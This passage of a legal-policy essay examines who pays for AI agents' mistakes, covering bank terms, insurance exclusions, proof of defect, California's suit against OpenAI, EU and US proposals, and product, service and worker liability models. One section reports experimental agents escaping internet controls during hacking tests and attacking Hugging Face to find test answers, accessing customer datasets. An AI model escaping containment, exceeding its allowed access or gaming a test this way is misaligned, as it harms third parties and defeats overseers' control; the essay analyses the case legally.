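The terms resemble the licence in the Mortenson case. A large company writes them, customers accept them by continuing to use the service, and hardly anyone can negotiate. But Timberline limited its liability for its own program, including a bug it already knew about. Wells Fargo did not make its customers' agents and cannot test or repair them, so its refusal to accept liability is more reasonable than a developer's refusal to accept liability for its own software.

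But the bank controls the payment system and can stop some errors more cheaply than anyone else by asking the customer to confirm an unusual transfer. A rule that puts every loss on customers gives the bank little reason to ask. The customer may also get nothing from the agent's developer, whose own terms are likely to limit what it pays. The customer can therefore face two disclaimers, the bank's and the developer's, where the user of an ordinary program faced one.

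Banks also have a commercial reason to dislike agents. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and an agent could move a customer's idle cash to an account that pays interest. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment company Apollo that paying 3 per cent on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. The banks' safety concerns may still be valid, but this incentive is a reason to look at less restrictive arrangements. In August the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to their investment accounts. Customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

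### What insurers exclude and what they sell

A business that has to pay for its agent's mistakes would normally insure against them. Until recently, most general liability policies did not mention AI, so a business could argue that they covered these mistakes. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for harm from generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, covering claims connected with almost any use of AI, for policies that insure company directors and professional mistakes.

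Agents can also cause many of an insurer's customers to lose money at once, a problem Musser described for ordinary software. An insurer might cover 10,000 businesses that each have a 1 per cent chance in a year of losing $100,000 to an agent's error. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $10 million, and in most years the number will be between 80 and 120. If the businesses all use the same model and lose money only when a faulty update affects them all, the insurer can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in claims in the other. The average annual cost is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive the bad year.

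Some companies sell cover for AI errors. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. If a chatbot was right 95 per cent of the time at the assessment and 85 per cent six months later, the business could claim for the resulting losses without anyone having to find out why the chatbot got worse. But a policy that covers only deterioration would not pay for a ruinous mistake by a chatbot that was still right 95 per cent of the time.

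### What a claimant has to prove

If the victim of an agent's mistake sues the developer, American product law often requires the victim to prove that the product had a defect, and a negligence claim requires proof that the developer was careless. Agents make several parts of that proof harder.

Timberline's programmer could reproduce the error message by setting up four conditions, but an expert witness who reruns an agent's task may see nothing wrong. If an agent makes a particular mistake in one run out of ten, there is a 35 per cent chance that the mistake will not appear in ten new runs. The claimant then has to rely on a log of the original run, which the developer or the business using the agent probably holds. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office did not disclose records of software faults, and subpostmasters were wrongly convicted.

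Even a complete log may not reveal a defect. Singh's lawyers could name Layout 6, but nobody can point to the part of a model that invented an order number. Courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect from the accident if a product fails in a way that sound products do not. That inference works for a new car whose brakes fail on the first day, but it works less well for a language model, because even the best models sometimes make things up.

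Many states also require the claimant to describe a reasonable safer design. The claimant could propose the developer's next model, but it may be worse at something else. The claimant has a better chance proposing a change to the ordinary code around the model. If a short check would have rejected the invented order number, a jury can understand both the check and how little it would have cost. But if the business that installed the agent was responsible for that check, the claim against the developer fails.

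Foreseeability is more contested. A careless company is generally liable only for the kinds of harm it could have foreseen. Developers can say that nobody could have predicted a particular output. Lawyers on the other side argued in 2026 that invented output is a foreseeable result of how companies design and train their models, and the research on hallucination by Kalai and colleagues supports that argument. The law does not normally require a defendant to foresee the exact accident. For example, a shop that leaves oil on its floor can foresee that someone will slip, even if it doesn't know who or when.

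That argument also works against users. If everyone knows that models invent things, a lawyer who files an unchecked citation is careless, and perhaps a shop that lets an agent issue refunds without review is too. Foreseeability alone therefore cannot determine whether the developer or the user should pay. Who could have prevented the harm matters more, and people outside the transaction usually could not have.

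### California's statute and its suit against OpenAI

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would probably have failed under this rule. A developer can still raise other defences, such as that its model did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was more to blame, and the claimant still has to prove the case.

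In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental agents when they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the test answers, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August, and California sued on 16 November.

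In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about safety (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

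OpenAI said that it was working to address such behaviour and that the case targeted a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). In August it had announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

OpenAI's reply is some evidence that it was not unusually careless, but an industry's common practice does not necessarily excuse a company. If every major laboratory has the same problem, each of them could also have foreseen it. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. The court held the owner liable even though most tugs did not carry radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

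The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both claims concern the company's conduct, so California can try to prove that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate without explaining why the agents attacked, which is the hardest part of a product claim.

The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, any profits from them, restitution, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person a company misled, which could make the total far larger. The penalties would not compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. Hugging Face had not bought OpenAI's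 experimental agents or agreed to take part in the test, so no licence or warning to users could have settled in advance who would bear its losses.

### Proposals in Brussels and Washington

The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for some claims of this kind. Claimants would still have had to show that someone was at fault, for instance by breaking a safety rule, but courts would have presumed that the fault influenced the AI system's output if that was reasonably likely. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Businesses as well as individuals could have claimed for any kind of loss that their national law recognised, whereas the Product Liability Directive excludes companies and purely financial losses.

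The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify European law. In a debate on 22 October 2026, the parties that normally support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, disagreed about whether to bring it back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", Stanciuc reports. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wanted a new law that would also cover development and testing. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU's AI Act already provided a full set of rules.

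The centre-right is not united on this. In the interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy non-profit, says that Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, has complained that the Commission enforces the AI Act too weakly. The interview also covers the Commission's view that the Act is sufficient. The Act lets the Commission investigate and fine developers, which may prevent some harm, but the fines do not go to victims. Kokalari's answer therefore addresses how companies should behave but not who pays when they fail to behave that way.

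The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, an AI policy publication, December 2026). Congress had not passed it or any rival bill by early December. The liability clause appears to fit Hugging Face's situation closely, since Hugging Face was a third party and OpenAI had not intended the attack. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

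A rule about third parties would do less to protect people whose own agents misspend their money. Representative Bill Foster asked in June whether the law was ready for cases where an agent's payment goes wrong, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

### An agent as a product

Lawmakers and courts could build on three existing approaches to liability. The first treats an agent as a product and makes its developer pay for harm from defects. It works best for physical injury. The developer is the only party that can retrain the model, it can spread the cost over all its customers, and an injured person has no practical way to judge the model in advance. European law already does this. In the United States, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could bring product liability claims against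 Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her teenage son's death. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a defect in an agent that does many jobs. A kettle has one purpose, so it is easy to say how safe it should be. The same language model may answer a shop's customers, write a contract and control a browser, with different instructions and tools each time. When a refund goes wrong, the model's developer can blame the shop's instructions and the shop can blame the model. Most of an agent's mistakes also cost money without injuring anyone, and product liability law generally does not cover those losses.

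### An agent as a service

In the second model, the supplier and the business that uses the agent agree by contract who pays for errors. Two well-informed companies can agree on an error rate and a price. A supplier might promise that an agent will get 99.5 per cent of a shop's refunds right, which allows 50 mistakes in a month of 10,000 refunds. If a check of the records finds 80, and the average mistake costs £25, the supplier pays for the extra 30, or £750. Neither side has to reproduce a failure or find its cause, and a supplier that improves its agent pays less.

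Few buyers can negotiate such a promise, and most have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Musser's proposal to hold software developers to a professional standard of care would help these buyers, because a disclaimer could not easily remove that duty. A contract still doesn't protect people outside it. Moffatt had no agreement with whoever supplied Air Canada's chatbot, and Hugging Face had none with OpenAI about its tests.

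### An agent as a worker

Society does not expect employers to prevent every mistake their workers make. An employer checks a new clerk's references, gives the clerk a small spending limit, has someone else count the till and buys insurance. If the clerk still carelessly harms a customer, the employer usually has to pay, even if it chose and supervised the clerk well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work and decides how much of it to delegate.

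Applied to agents, this model would make the business that deploys an agent responsible for its mistakes as it would be for a clerk's. A court judges a clerk's mistake by what a careful clerk would have done. It doesn't need to find the mistake's internal cause or reproduce it, so the model requires none of the four properties of ordinary software. The decision in *Moffatt* came close to this in practice, although the tribunal based it on the airline's own lack of care. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already held customers responsible for transactions by people they had authorised, including transactions "you did not want or intend". The November terms extended much the same treatment to software.

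The rule could also cover an agent that disobeys. Employers are often liable for a worker who does an authorised job in a forbidden way, but not for one who abandons the job for purposes of their own. OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on a test OpenAI had set, so a court that followed this reasoning might well hold OpenAI liable for how they did it.

The comparison with a human worker fails in one important respect, because a fault in a model may harm every shop that uses it at once, and none of them can retrain it. A clerk's bad day harms only one shop, whose manager can retrain or dismiss the clerk. A small shop using a model would pay for mistakes that only the developer could prevent, and the developer's standard terms would protect the developer from the shop's claim. Vicarious liability gives outsiders someone to sue, but the developer will have little reason to improve the model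 unless the shop can recover at least part of the loss from the developer.
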